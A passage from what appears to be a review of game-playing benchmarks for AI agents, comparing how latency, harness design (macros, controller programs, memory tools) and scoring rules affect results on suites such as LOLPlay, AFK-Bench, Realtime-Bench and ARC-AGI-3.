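Most of the tasks have much weaker opposition than a normal match. Twenty-six have no opposing champions, only the computer-controlled soldiers, monsters and towers found in every match. The other ten add computer-controlled champions at beginner difficulty.

Yu tested three models at three levels of reasoning effort, with one run per task. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of tasks passed, followed by the average percentage of subgoals met.

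| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.0 / 37.7 | 25.0 / 40.3 | 16.7 / 33.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9 / 32.1 | 11.1 / 31.3 | 11.1 / 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 5.6 / 22.2 | 2.8 / 20.0 | 0.0 / 18.1 |

More reasoning did not help any model pass more tasks. Astra's average reply took 7.5 seconds at low effort and 16.7 seconds at high effort, so it had fewer chances to act at high effort. DeepSeek replied in about three seconds at low effort, but speed alone was not enough. In one recorded match, it kept clicking in the wrong places and spent many of its steps in the shop without completing a purchase.

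Of the 324 runs, 40 succeeded. Thirty-eight of these involved earning resources or developing the champion, and the other two required reaching level 5 with at most one death. The agents met none of the 45 subgoals that required killing an enemy champion and none of the 27 that required helping a teammate do so.

Two people who had each played more than 200 matches completed all 36 tasks under the same conditions. Yu presents this as proof that the tasks are possible, not as an estimate of how people in general would do. GameWorld's novice had never seen the games, so the gaps between humans and models in the two suites are not comparable.

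### One run under three scoring rules

In one LOLPlay task, the champion Warwick must kill a monster called a Voidgrub and then destroy a particular enemy tower, all within 12 minutes. In GPT-6 Astra's attempt at medium effort, one screenshot showed Warwick fighting Voidgrubs. The model took 145 seconds to reply to it, compared with its average of 8.4 seconds. Less than four seconds after the screenshot, Warwick killed a Voidgrub, presumably still following an earlier order, and twelve seconds later he died. The model's next click was stale because it was aimed at the fight, and by the next frame an inactivity warning covered that spot. The tower was never destroyed.

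The three scoring rules give this run different scores.

| Rule | What the agent must do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-game completion | Win the match | 0% |
| Task success | Meet all three subgoals | 0% |
| Partial progress | Meet as many subgoals as possible | 33% |

The 33% depends on how the designer divided the task. Yu's three subgoals are the Voidgrub, the tower and the correct order. An agent that never destroys the tower cannot satisfy the last one, so counting only the two objectives would give 50%. Task success avoids this problem but gives the run the same score as one in which Warwick stood still throughout. It can also hide a near miss, as in GameWorld's *Minecraft* clone, where the evaluator recorded a failure for an agent that was 90% of the way to its target when it ran out of actions.

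Partial scores can also reward doing nothing. Some LOLPlay subgoals only require the agent to avoid something, such as dying or learning a certain ability. DeepSeek reached the 100-reply limit in 55 of its runs at low and medium effort. It met 28 subgoals in those runs, 23 of which were of this kind. Its partial score of 18.1% at high effort, where it passed no tasks, is therefore weak evidence of skill.

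GameWorld's formula subtracts the starting value, so an agent that changes nothing scores zero. Unlike the human-normalised Atari scores, it doesn't subtract the score random play would earn. This may be why even weak models make about 50% progress in runner games, where staying alive for a while can add to the score.

### Scores close to zero

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that nearly everyone scores close to zero. Such a test cannot separate a model that almost succeeded from one that had no chance, and luck can decide the ranking. VideoGameBench is a clear example. When Zhang and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on *Kirby* five times, it reached the checkpoint in four. If the failed run had been the one counted, Gemini would have scored zero on *Kirby* and, with its other scores unchanged, ranked below GPT-4o overall.

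Floor effects also limit what the secret games can show. The CoinRun experiments detected memorised levels by comparing scores on practised and new ones. A similar comparison of public and secret games needs reasonably high scores on the public games, but VideoGameBench scores were almost all zero on both sets. The result is therefore not evidence for or against contamination. *Game2Player* (2026) also excludes whole games from its training recordings, holding back 50 games with 287 tasks. A larger held-out set gives a more precise comparison, but only if models can do some of the tasks.

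A model that scores zero may still be able to succeed. If an agent fails all of *n* independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is roughly 3/*n*. DeepSeek at high effort failed all 36 LOLPlay tasks, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 8% on tasks like these. A single failed run of a game gives almost no information about how often the model would fail.

Shorter or easier tasks are one remedy. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) divides 20 Game Boy games into 50 tasks each, so an agent can score without getting far into any game. *Gym-Anything-RT* has four easier versions of every game. On the real-time games, GPT-6 Luna passed 1% at the highest difficulty and 15% at the lowest. The lowest difficulty therefore leaves room to measure whether a similar model is better or worse.

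Once most models can finish a game, completion no longer distinguishes them, so SpeedrunBench scores how quickly an agent finishes.

### Rankings and causes

A suite can show which model did best under its rules, but changing a rule may change the ranking. In LOLPlay, DeepSeek at low and medium effort usually ran out of replies, while GPT-6 Astra at high effort usually ran out of time. A higher reply limit would mainly have helped DeepSeek, and longer matches would mainly have helped Astra.

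Rankings can also combine very different kinds of agent. *AtariBench* (2026) tests general-purpose models on 20 Atari games and compares them with agents trained by reinforcement learning on 16 of these. The specialised agents, which had practised the games they were tested on, came first in 14 of the 16. The test lasted 30 seconds and had no sticky actions. The result shows that practice on a game still gives an advantage over general ability, but it doesn't show which ability the general-purpose models lack. Ranks also don't show how far apart the agents are, so AtariBench gives the raw scores too.

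Ouyang and colleagues try to find the causes of failure by sorting their games by the main skill each requires. Models did worst on open-ended games and on games of basic control and timing, such as *Breakout*, and from this they infer that timing and long tasks are weak points. But a model that misses the ball in *Breakout* may have misjudged where the ball was, moved the paddle the wrong distance or misunderstood the controls, and its score doesn't distinguish between these errors. Yu is more cautious about the Warwick run, noting that it is impossible to tell from the log whether the delay caused the death.

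To find out why a model fails, researchers have to change one thing and keep the rest of the game the same. *lmgame-Bench* lets them separately switch on and off the parts of the harness that supply perception, memory or reasoning. *Gym-Anything-RT* can pause the game while the model thinks. Pausing raised Astra's pass rate from 9% to 75%, so time pressure caused most of its failures in real time. GPT-6 Luna's pass rate across all five difficulty levels rose only from 6.0% to 29.8% with pausing, so it would have failed most of the games however long it had to think.

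## Experiments that compare a running clock with a paused one

The cost of a slow reply depends on how fast the game moves. If a game advances in steps of fixed length, the number of steps that pass during one decision is:

steps missed = latency / step length

*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a three-dimensional shooting game for up to four characters. In one setting, the game waits at every step until all the models have replied. In two others, it advances one step every 250 or every 40 milliseconds, whether or not they have replied. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a median latency of 3,235 milliseconds, so a typical decision took about 13 steps in the 250-millisecond setting and 81 in the 40-millisecond one.

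### Stale actions and idle characters

In the cooperative level, four characters controlled by the same model have five minutes to collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on the share of coins collected. For comparison, the researchers ran a simple bot that follows fixed rules and responds almost instantly. The shooting figures in the table also include the game's other levels.

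| | Game waits | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cooperative score | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shots that hit a target (%) | 82 | 61 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, turret attacks that hit it (%) | 31 | 66 | 89 |
| Scripted bot, cooperative score | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Gemini scores more than twice as much as the bot when the game waits, and far less than the bot when it doesn't.

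The models also received the game state as text, including the coordinates of the coins, so this was not strict raw-screen play. But Gemini's cooperative score still fell from 0.66 to 0.11 at 250 milliseconds when it had only the picture, so the text doesn't explain the drop. The models also ran with thinking mode switched off, so their latencies are shorter than they would be if they reasoned at length.

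A bigger problem for interpreting the score is that each reply controls a character for only one step, and the character then stands still until the next reply. In a full five-minute match with 40-millisecond steps, Gemini would send about 93 actions per character, which together last less than four seconds. The low score therefore reflects both stale actions and characters that hardly ever move.

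Shooting accuracy is better evidence of staleness, because it doesn't depend on how many shots a character fires. It fell from 82% to 23%, as one would expect if targets had often moved by the time the character fired. The turret figure is more ambiguous. A turret has to turn towards a character before it fires, so a character that stands still is an easy target even if its few actions are well chosen.

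Wang and colleagues ran Qwen 3.5 27B on their own hardware and added artificial delays to change the latency without changing the model. With 250-millisecond steps, a three-second delay cut its average score across the four levels from 0.33 to 0.12. Latency must have caused this drop, but the share of steps with a new action also fell, from 74% to 8%, so this experiment, too, doesn't separate the effect of stale actions from that of idle steps.

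*The World Won't Wait* keeps the last command active until the next one arrives, so that characters don't stand idle. In one recorded game of *Snake*, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. The model chose to turn left, which was safe in the position it had received, but the reply took 824 milliseconds. By then the snake had moved down one square, and it lost the game by turning into a deadly decoy.

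The effect of latency can be hard to see in head-to-head scores. In ROAR's competitive level, where the characters fight one another, the small model Gemma-4 E4B scored 0.07 when the game waited and 0.11 with 40-millisecond steps, probably because its stronger opponents had become less dangerous rather than because it played better.

### Letting one reply control many actions

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a better harness can make up for a slow model. AFK-Bench has three sets of 40 games, which they label hostile (idling does harm), benign (idling only loses time) and turn-based. In each episode, an agent may use up to 100 model calls, 2,000 actions and 2,000 seconds of game time, which includes thinking time when the clock runs.

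The AutoPILOT harness gives the model three ways to act in each call. The model can send a single action, as in most harnesses. It can send a macro, a list of up to 200 actions that the harness carries out in order without checking the screen. Or it can write a controller, a short Python program that takes screenshots, chooses actions with ordinary code and plays for up to two minutes without another model call. A controller step takes about 0.4 seconds, while the median call to GPT-6.1 Sol takes 6.1 seconds. The model resumes control when the program ends or requests help, or when the harness detects a major change of scene.

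The main comparison is with VISTA, a harness that has a visual memory but sends at most one action per call. The table gives success rates with GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning effort.

| Games | VISTA, paused (%) | VISTA, running (%) | AutoPILOT, paused (%) | AutoPILOT, running (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFK-Bench, hostile | 56.7 | 16.7 | 73.3 | 62.5 |
| AFK-Bench, benign | 55.8 | 37.5 | 63.3 | 60.0 |
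| AFK-Bench, turn-based | 55.8 | 60.8 | 82.5 | 83.3 |
| AFK-Bench, all | 56.1 | 38.3 | 73.1 | 68.6 |
| GameWorld | 84.1 | 42.9 | 82.9 | 80.0 |

The turn-based games serve as a control, because the clock should not affect them. VISTA scored five points higher on them with the clock running, which gives an idea of how much these figures vary by chance. Its 40-point drop in hostile games is far larger.

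AutoPILOT also leads on AFK-Bench when the clock is paused, so latency doesn't explain all of its lead. VISTA needs a call for every action, and it had used all 100 calls in 208 of its 222 failures with a running clock. AutoPILOT averaged 681 actions from 43 calls. In a separate run with 300 calls, VISTA's success rate with a running clock rose from 37.5% to 55.0%, so the limit on calls explains part of the difference between the harnesses on AFK-Bench.

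Ouyang and colleagues' GameWorld gives a cleaner comparison because its tasks are short. With the clock paused, the two harnesses were about equally successful, and only 3 of VISTA's 27 failures came from running out of calls. With the clock running, VISTA lost 41.2 points. AutoPILOT lost 2.9, which could be due to chance. Both harnesses' absolute scores are somewhat inflated, since doing nothing or pressing keys at random for a minute can complete 34 of the 170 tasks.

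To find out which part of AutoPILOT mattered, Zhao and colleagues removed its tools one at a time, again with GPT-6.1 Sol and a running clock.

| Version | Hostile games (%) | All games (%) | Calls per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoPILOT | 62.5 | 68.6 | 43 |
| No controllers | 50.8 | 64.7 | 58 |
| No macros | 62.5 | 67.5 | 46 |
| Neither | 22.5 | 45.8 | 81 |
| VISTA | 16.7 | 38.3 | 80 |

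Removing either tool lowers the overall score only slightly because the other can largely replace it. Removing both lowers the score in hostile games by 40 points. The version with neither tool still did somewhat better than VISTA, apparently because AutoPILOT adds advice on how to play and information about restarts and the model's remaining budget.

The researchers also simulated models of different speeds by freezing the game while the model wrote its reply, then letting it run for as long as the reply would have taken at a chosen number of tokens per second. On the hostile and benign games, AutoPILOT with GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 55.0% of the time at 10 tokens per second, 63.8% at 200 and 66.3% with the clock paused. A slow model takes longer to write a controller, but the controller then plays at full speed. VISTA succeeded only 38.8% of the time at 200 tokens per second, compared with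 57.5% with the clock paused.

AutoPILOT's results depend heavily on restarts. In hostile games it won only 11.7% of episodes without losing first, barely more than VISTA's 8.3%. With up to 20 restarts, AutoPILOT won 54.2% and VISTA 15.8%. An attempt lasted about 50 seconds with either harness, but AutoPILOT used two calls per attempt and VISTA used eight, so AutoPILOT could make many more attempts. The 62.5% success rate in hostile games is therefore evidence that the model can work out how to win an unfamiliar game after several losses. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that winning such a game on the first attempt remains unsolved.

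### A program that dodges bullets

The researchers published a controller that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote for the shooter *Praxis Fighter X*. The program is about 20 lines long and repeats the same steps up to 240 times:

1. It takes a screenshot, which is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high.
2. It looks for bluish pixels in a band near the bottom of the picture and takes their median horizontal position as the position of the ship. If it finds too few, it assumes that the ship is in the middle.
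3. It marks bright red and magenta pixels as bullets, ignoring the top of the picture and the strips at the sides where the game displays information.
4. It keeps only the bullets in the lower part of the screen that are within 150 pixels of the ship horizontally, and averages their horizontal positions.
5. If the average is to the left of the ship, it chooses right. Otherwise it chooses left. With no bullets nearby, it sweeps from side to side, and near the edge of the screen it turns back.
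6. It holds the fire key and the chosen arrow key for 0.18 seconds.

In the recorded episode, GPT-6.1 Sol began with a macro and lost three times in the first 44 seconds. The controller then took over, played 103 steps without another loss and won 42 seconds later. The whole episode took six model calls. In the main experiment, AutoPILOT won this game in all three episodes and VISTA won in none.

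The program is crude and doesn't track how bullets move. When there are bullets on both sides of the ship, the average can fall in the empty space between them, so the ship may dodge away from that space and into a bullet. The program still works because the game gives bullets a distinctive colour and the ship moves along a line.

To win, GPT-6.1 Sol had to identify the ship and the bullets in earlier frames, locate the display panels, choose colour ranges that would tell them apart, and write a controller. It could do all this slowly, before the controller started. During the dodging, the controller used a colour filter to detect objects and an if-statement to choose moves. The result is evidence that the model can understand a scene well enough to write a program for it, but not that it can follow fast-moving objects itself.

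Another of the paper's experiments suggests that many of the games don't require fast perception. Zhao and colleagues ran a version in which controllers could not take screenshots, so the model had to plan timed sequences of actions from the frames it saw between programs. The model won 78 of the 120 games this way, compared with 83 using the full harness in a matching run, and 23 of the 40 hostile games, compared with 26. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance. Most of AutoPILOT's advantage therefore comes from carrying out many actions per call, whether or not the controller checks the screen between them. Repeating the experiment with sticky actions, which ruined the Brute's stored sequences in Atari games, would be a good test of how many of these wins depend on precise timing.

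A model can also use code to plan. In *Trichromat*, the model wrote the first room's rules as a Python program, which searched for and found a 25-move solution. The model solved all three rooms with 14 calls. VISTA, which worked one move at a time, solved two rooms before reaching its limit.

*Gym-Anything-RT* measures how much code helps in games designed to demand quick reactions. When GPT-6 Astra could run its own programs, its pass rate with a running clock rose from 9% to 31%, still far below the 75% it reached with the clock paused. For the rotating keyboard, it wrote a script that found each moving key by comparing the screen with stored images and clicked within 200 milliseconds. Code helped less here than in AFK-Bench, possibly because the games' designers had tried to rule out planning ahead.

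A harness that permits controllers tests whether a model can write code that plays the game, while one that sends a single action per call tests whether the model can play the game itself, which is closer to what people usually mean by raw-screen play. Zhao and colleagues point out that controllers are also more likely to work in flat browser games, where colour often identifies an object, than in a cluttered three-dimensional scene.

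### Serving speed and fast models

*Realtime-Bench*, from October 2026, uses a token clock so that server speed doesn't affect the comparison. The clock advances one second for every 64 tokens, so a reply of *n* tokens takes effect *n*/64 seconds after the screenshot.

The benchmark has 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning an online auction. It isn't strict raw-screen play, because the harness marks and describes the elements on the screen that the agent can use. At high reasoning effort, the success rates of two models were:

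| Model | Paused clock (%) | Token clock (%) | Running clock (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70 | 30 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70 | 34 | 24 |

Both models did much worse with a running clock than with a paused one, even when time was measured in tokens so that server speed made no difference. The size of the gap depends on how many tokens count as one second. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 succeeded at 30% of the tasks with 32 tokens per second, 44% with 64 and 56% with 128, compared with 62% when the clock was paused. Measuring time in tokens makes models comparable with one another, but it doesn't determine how much delay is fair.

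GPT-6 Astra did best of the agents when the clock was running, with a success rate of 44% in its best run. It completed 36% of the tasks all three times it tried them. In the games alone, the best agent succeeded 31.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for people recruited online. The people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds.

Quick replies alone were not enough to do well. OpenAI Decisions, a model that picks from a list of possible actions instead of writing text, replied in 1.1 seconds on average but succeeded at only 8% to 12% of the tasks.

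*The World Won't Wait*, also from October 2026, compares fast and slow models in 180 tasks from six types of game. Its benchmark, RealtimeBench, is unrelated to the other benchmark of that name. The models receive text descriptions of the game state, so they can't fail by misreading the picture. GPT-6.1 Sol, here at medium reasoning effort, took 19 seconds per reply on average. Jev, a small model built for fast decisions, took about half a second. Sol did better than Jev in five of the six types of game when the clock was paused. With the clock running, Sol averaged 1.5 points and Jev 13.5, on a scale where 100 is a fixed target for each game.

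A benchmark that pauses the game and one that doesn't can therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders. Neither model played well when the games kept running, and the best of the 13 models tested averaged only 16.6 points.

The researchers then used the slow model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to teach the fast one, Jev. Between attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol studied Jev's failures, tried alternatives in paused or slowed games and wrote instructions. After two rounds, Jev's average on separate test tasks rose from 13.5 to 24.2. AutoPILOT also has a slow model prepare what something faster carries out, but its model prepares the programs during the episode, while the game runs.

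### More reasoning under time pressure

More reasoning usually improves decisions but delays them, and the studies disagree about which effect is larger. In *Realtime-Bench*, higher reasoning effort improved the results of all six models tested with a paused clock. With a running clock, six of nine models did worse at high effort than at low, by 2.7 to 7.3 percentage points averaged over three runs, and the other three gained at most 1.3. *Gym-Anything-RT* also found no real benefit under time pressure. Moving from the lowest to the highest effort tested raised GPT-6 Astra's pass rate from 58% to 66% on games that don't need quick reactions, but only from 8% to 9% on those that do. Yu likewise found that more reasoning didn't help any model pass more tasks in *League of Legends*.

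Zhao and colleagues instead found gains from high effort in AFK-Bench with the clock running. VISTA's success rate rose from 38.3% to 42.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 30.0% to 36.7% with Claude Opus 5.5. AutoPILOT improved much more with Opus, from 53.3% to 69.2%. With Sol it gained only three points, which could be chance, and with Claude Fable 5.2 it won the same number of games at both effort levels.

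Differences between the tests could explain much of the disagreement. A third of the AFK-Bench games are turn-based, so thinking longer carries no risk in them, and a player who loses a running game can try again. In Realtime-Bench, a single late decision may lose the game. In one of its *Gomoku* games, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates when it had only 10 to move.

The effect of longer thinking also depends on the harness. In AutoPILOT, a longer call can produce a better controller, which then makes hundreds of decisions without further delay. When the model is called for each action, the extra thinking delays every action.

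The simulated generation speeds allow a more direct test, because they change how much game time passes while the model thinks but keep the model, harness and games the same. The table gives the success rates of Claude Opus 5.5 with AutoPILOT in the 80 hostile and benign games.

| Tokens per second | Low effort (%) | High effort (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.3 | 31.3 |
| 25 | 43.8 | 42.5 |
| 50 | 45.0 | 46.3 |
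| 100 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| 200 | 48.8 | 62.5 |
| Clock paused | 52.5 | 63.8 |

High reasoning effort does slightly worse at 10 tokens per second and clearly better at 200. Each percentage comes from one episode per game, so the five-point difference at the slowest speed is only four games. The overall pattern still explains why the studies conflict, since extra reasoning helps once the model can finish it quickly enough.

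ROAR supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues added memory and several rounds of reasoning to each decision. When the game paused for each decision, these additions improved cooperative play for both models tested, but they raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's median latency from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. With the clock running, Gemini gained little at 250 milliseconds per step and did worse at 40. For Qwen 3.5 9B, which the researchers ran locally, the additions raised latency only from about 97 to 186 milliseconds, and its score at 250 milliseconds per step rose from 0.00 to 0.05.

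### How much is speed and how much is ability

Pausing the clock roughly divides an agent's failures into those that go away and those that remain. If an agent succeeds 9% of the time with the clock running and 75% with it paused, its failure rate falls from 91% to 25%, so pausing removes 73% of the failures. The table applies this calculation to several of the experiments.

| Test | Model and harness | Running (%) | Paused (%) | Failures removed by pausing (%) |
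|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-Anything-RT | GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 9.0 | 75.0 | 73 |
| GameWorld | GPT-6.1 Sol, VISTA | 42.9 | 84.1 | 72 |
| Realtime-Bench | Claude Opus 5, high effort | 14.0 | 70.0 | 65 |
| AFK-Bench, hostile | GPT-6.1 Sol, VISTA | 16.7 | 56.7 | 48 |
| AFK-Bench, hostile | GPT-6.1 Sol, AutoPILOT | 62.5 | 73.3 | 29 |
| AFK-Bench, hostile | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, VISTA | 10.0 | 25.0 | 17 |
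| AFK-Bench, hostile | Hy4-flash, VISTA | 7.5 | 12.5 | 5 |

For strong models that send one action per call, the delay accounts for about half to three quarters of the failures in games where time matters. It accounts for a much smaller share of the failures of weaker models, which lose most of these games even with unlimited time. Hy4-flash with VISTA, for example, would still play poorly if it were faster.

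The two AFK-Bench rows for GPT-6.1 Sol show that "speed" depends on the harness as well as the model. AutoPILOT cut the failure rate with a running clock from 83.3% to 37.5% without making the model reply any faster. Much of the harm from latency came from a harness that allowed only one action per reply. Some of AutoPILOT's advantage is unrelated to the clock, since it also did better when the game paused.

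The failures that remain with a paused clock are not a pure measure of ability either. On AFK-Bench, they include games in which VISTA ran out of calls. Deciding how long to think is also arguably an ability. With the token clock, Claude Opus 5 succeeded at 44% of the Realtime-Bench tasks at low effort but only 30% at high effort, although it did better at high effort when the clock was paused. It evidently did not shorten its reasoning enough when time was short.

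Slowing a game down comes closer to giving a model human reaction time than pausing it does. *Gym-Anything-RT* ran its games at one sixty-fourth of normal speed, so a ten-second reply used 0.16 seconds of game time. GPT-6 Astra then passed 57% of them. The researcher who played 20 of the games at normal speed passed 45%, with a margin of error wide enough to include Astra's result. On these small games, the model's decisions may already be about as good as a person's when the delay is similar, though this compares it with only one player. Astra still failed a quarter of the games with the clock fully paused, and changing the clock can't show whether Astra misread the screen or chose a bad plan.

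## Experiments that change what the model sees, remembers and can use

Changing only the harness can help show whether a model misread the frame, forgot earlier frames or planned badly. For example, researchers might show the model a grid of numbers instead of a picture, or let it look back at earlier frames. Much of the recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games.

### ARC-AGI-3

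The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces 135 small games that the foundation's studio designed to be unfamiliar. Each frame is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The game changes only when the player acts. The designers left out time pressure to test reasoning rather than reflexes.

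The official harness sends each frame to the model as rows of numbers, where each number represents one cell's colour. The numbers contain nothing a human player couldn't see, but this isn't strict raw-screen play because the model never has to interpret a picture.

Knowledge from game guides is much less of a problem here than in Pokémon. The games avoid letters, digits, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", and only 25 of them are public. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers. It reserves another 55 for a competition. Developers could still train a model on similar games.

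The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency or RHAE, compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people took. For each level the agent completes:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

"Human actions" is roughly the median number of actions taken by first-time players who finished the level. If that number is 10, an agent that takes 20 actions scores 25% for the level and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels carry more weight, so an agent that completes the first three of five levels at human pace and then gets stuck scores 40% for the game.

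A score of 100% is harder to reach than "human level" suggests, because the baseline excludes players who gave up. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

At launch in March 2026, all four frontier models tested scored below 1%. The table shows some later results on the semi-private games. The standard harness carries forward only what the model writes in its replies. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning.

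| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness (%) | Adapted harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |

ARC Prize gives the July figures in *Results* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the standard scores for November in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Fable's 97.7% appears in the list of results without a named harness, but it is so far above the model's standard score that it presumably comes from the adapted one. If so, the two November models swap ranks when the harness changes, although both score close to the maximum with the adapted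 harness.

### VISTA, one change at a time

The VISTA harness did badly with a running clock in Zhao and colleagues' tests, largely because it sends one action per call. In *VISTA*, its designers Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested it on games that wait for each action.

At each turn, the VISTA harness gives the model a 512×512-pixel image of the current frame. It stores every frame the game has produced, including those in the short animations between turns. The model can use one tool to retrieve one or more of these frames and enlarge any part of them, and another to read the exact colour values of chosen pixels. The model also keeps two files of notes, one for lasting knowledge about the game and one for the current level. When the conversation approaches 200,000 tokens, the model writes a summary and starts a new conversation, with the notes and stored frames still available. VISTA has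 no second model to help with reasoning, and it uses the same prompt for every ARC-AGI-3 game.

Han and colleagues started from the official harness and added the parts one after another to see which mattered. They used GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort on the 25 public games.

| Harness | Score (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, frames as text grids | 13.33 | – |
| Pictures instead of text grids | 47.32 | 34.0 |
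| Looser limits on actions and time | 51.66 | 4.3 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82 | 14.2 |
| Notes | 70.05 | 4.2 |
| Stored frames and the inspection tool | 94.10 | 24.1 |
| Exact pixel values | 99.00 | 4.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's weights stayed the same throughout. It eventually finished all 25 games, and only one, ls20, kept its average score below 100%. The model could therefore infer the games' rules and plan well enough to win, so its low official score didn't reflect a lack of either ability. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% with VISTA in 7,302 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135.

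Each gain depends on what the harness already contained. Notes added only about four points, for instance, but they were added after the continuous conversation, which had already given the model a memory of its earlier moves.

### Perception or memory?

The jump from 13.33% to 47.32% does not prove that the model understands pictures better than grids of numbers, because the two scores were also obtained through different software. The official score of 13.33% came through OpenAI's programming interface, and all the later ones came through Codex, the company's coding tool. Han and colleagues therefore treat 13.33% as an outside reference and not as part of the controlled series.

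A picture also takes up less of the model's memory than a text grid, about 308 tokens instead of about 4,000. The official harness sends up to seven frames after each action and discards the oldest turns once the conversation passes its limit, which Han and colleagues give as 175,000 tokens. If every action produced seven frames, the conversation could hold about six actions' worth of text grids or about 80 actions' worth of pictures. A model that sees only its last six actions will have trouble learning the rules of a new game, however well it reads each frame.

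A further experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers used text grids instead of pictures in the complete VISTA harness, the score stayed about the same and the model needed slightly more actions. The main difference was token use, at 71.9 million tokens per game for text and 30.7 million for pictures. Since the format of the frame hardly affected success once the model had good ways of remembering, the large first step was probably mostly due to memory.

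Looser limits raised the score by 4.3 points because some runs had ended too early. The official harness stops a run after five times the human number of actions on a level, or after 12 hours. Han and colleagues allowed 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game. The gain shows that the model was still making progress when the official rules would have stopped it, but it doesn't measure perception or memory.

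The continuous conversation is a clearer test of memory. Previously, each request produced one action, and the harness cut off the oldest part of the history. After the change, the model could continue in one conversation, with a summary of whatever no longer fitted. The notes added another form of memory, but the same step also introduced an instruction to build and revise a compact model of the game, which may account for some of the improvement.

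Stored frames brought the largest gain in the controlled series, 24 points, by helping with both memory and perception. In one game, the board reset and the model used memory, retrieving four frames from the previous 22 turns to piece together a map. In another, it enlarged three small blocks about 13 times to see which side of each had a purple mark, which is perception because the marks were already on the screen. Han and colleagues added both abilities in a single step, so the gain cannot be divided between them.

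VISTA was also tested on BabyVision, a set of questions about still images, which involve no history. On 39 questions about mazes and tangled lines, GPT-5.6 Sol got 41.0% right when it answered in one go and averaged 63.2% with VISTA's tools. People get about 92% of these questions right. Looking again at parts of a picture evidently helps perception, although the tools also gave the model more steps in which to think. Halving the model's context to 100,000 tokens lowered its ARC-AGI-3 score by only 0.4 points, so a model that can look things up needs to hold much less in its context.

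Exact pixel values added another 4.9 points, most likely by correcting errors of perception, since they let the model check colours it might misjudge from the image. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because three runs of the complete harness scored between 98.90% and 99.23%, though scores may vary more with the weaker versions.

The best evidence about perception comes from Han and colleagues, who rendered the ARC-AGI-3 games in three dimensions without changing the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 99.00% to 84.12%, and it took 20,640 actions instead of 9,126. Since the puzzles were the same, the extra difficulty must come from reading the scene. But the human baseline comes from the flat versions, and people might also need more actions in 3D. ARC-AGI-3's flat coloured squares are unusually easy to perceive, so a model that reads them almost perfectly may still struggle to read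 the screen in a shooter.

VISTA does not make up for a weak model. It scored 66.93% with GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller open model. On GameWorld's paused browser games, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 63.3% of the tasks on average, which put it between the human novice and the expert. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the expert with the same harness.

Contamination could have inflated the ARC-AGI-3 scores. Both models were released after the public games, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the games may have been in the training data. Contamination would affect the step-by-step comparison less than the final score, because any memorised solutions would have been available to GPT-5.6 Sol at every step.

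### Text against pictures in other games

Earlier models had more trouble with pictures. *BALROG* (Paglieri et al., 2024) tested models on several games with text descriptions alone and with both text and pictures. Several models did worse when pictures were added, even though they still had the same text. These models are now more than two years old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

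lmgame-Bench approaches the question through its harness. Its perception module writes out what is on the screen as text, so the model no longer has to read the picture. Its memory module supplies recent moves and the model's own reflections on them. If a model fails at a box-pushing puzzle when it sees the picture but succeeds when it gets the same board as text, perception was the obstacle. If only the memory module helps, the model was probably losing track of what it had tried.

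In a newer comparison from ROAR, removing the text data lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperative score only from 0.78 to 0.66 when the game waited for the model. Perception therefore caused far less of its difficulty than having to play in real time did.

Text helped in ROAR and made little difference in VISTA, which is unsurprising given the different kinds of text involved. ROAR's text includes the coordinates of the coins, so the harness has already done part of the perception. An ARC-AGI-3 text grid only copies the picture as numbers, so the model still has to work out which cells form an object.

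### The PokéAgent Challenge

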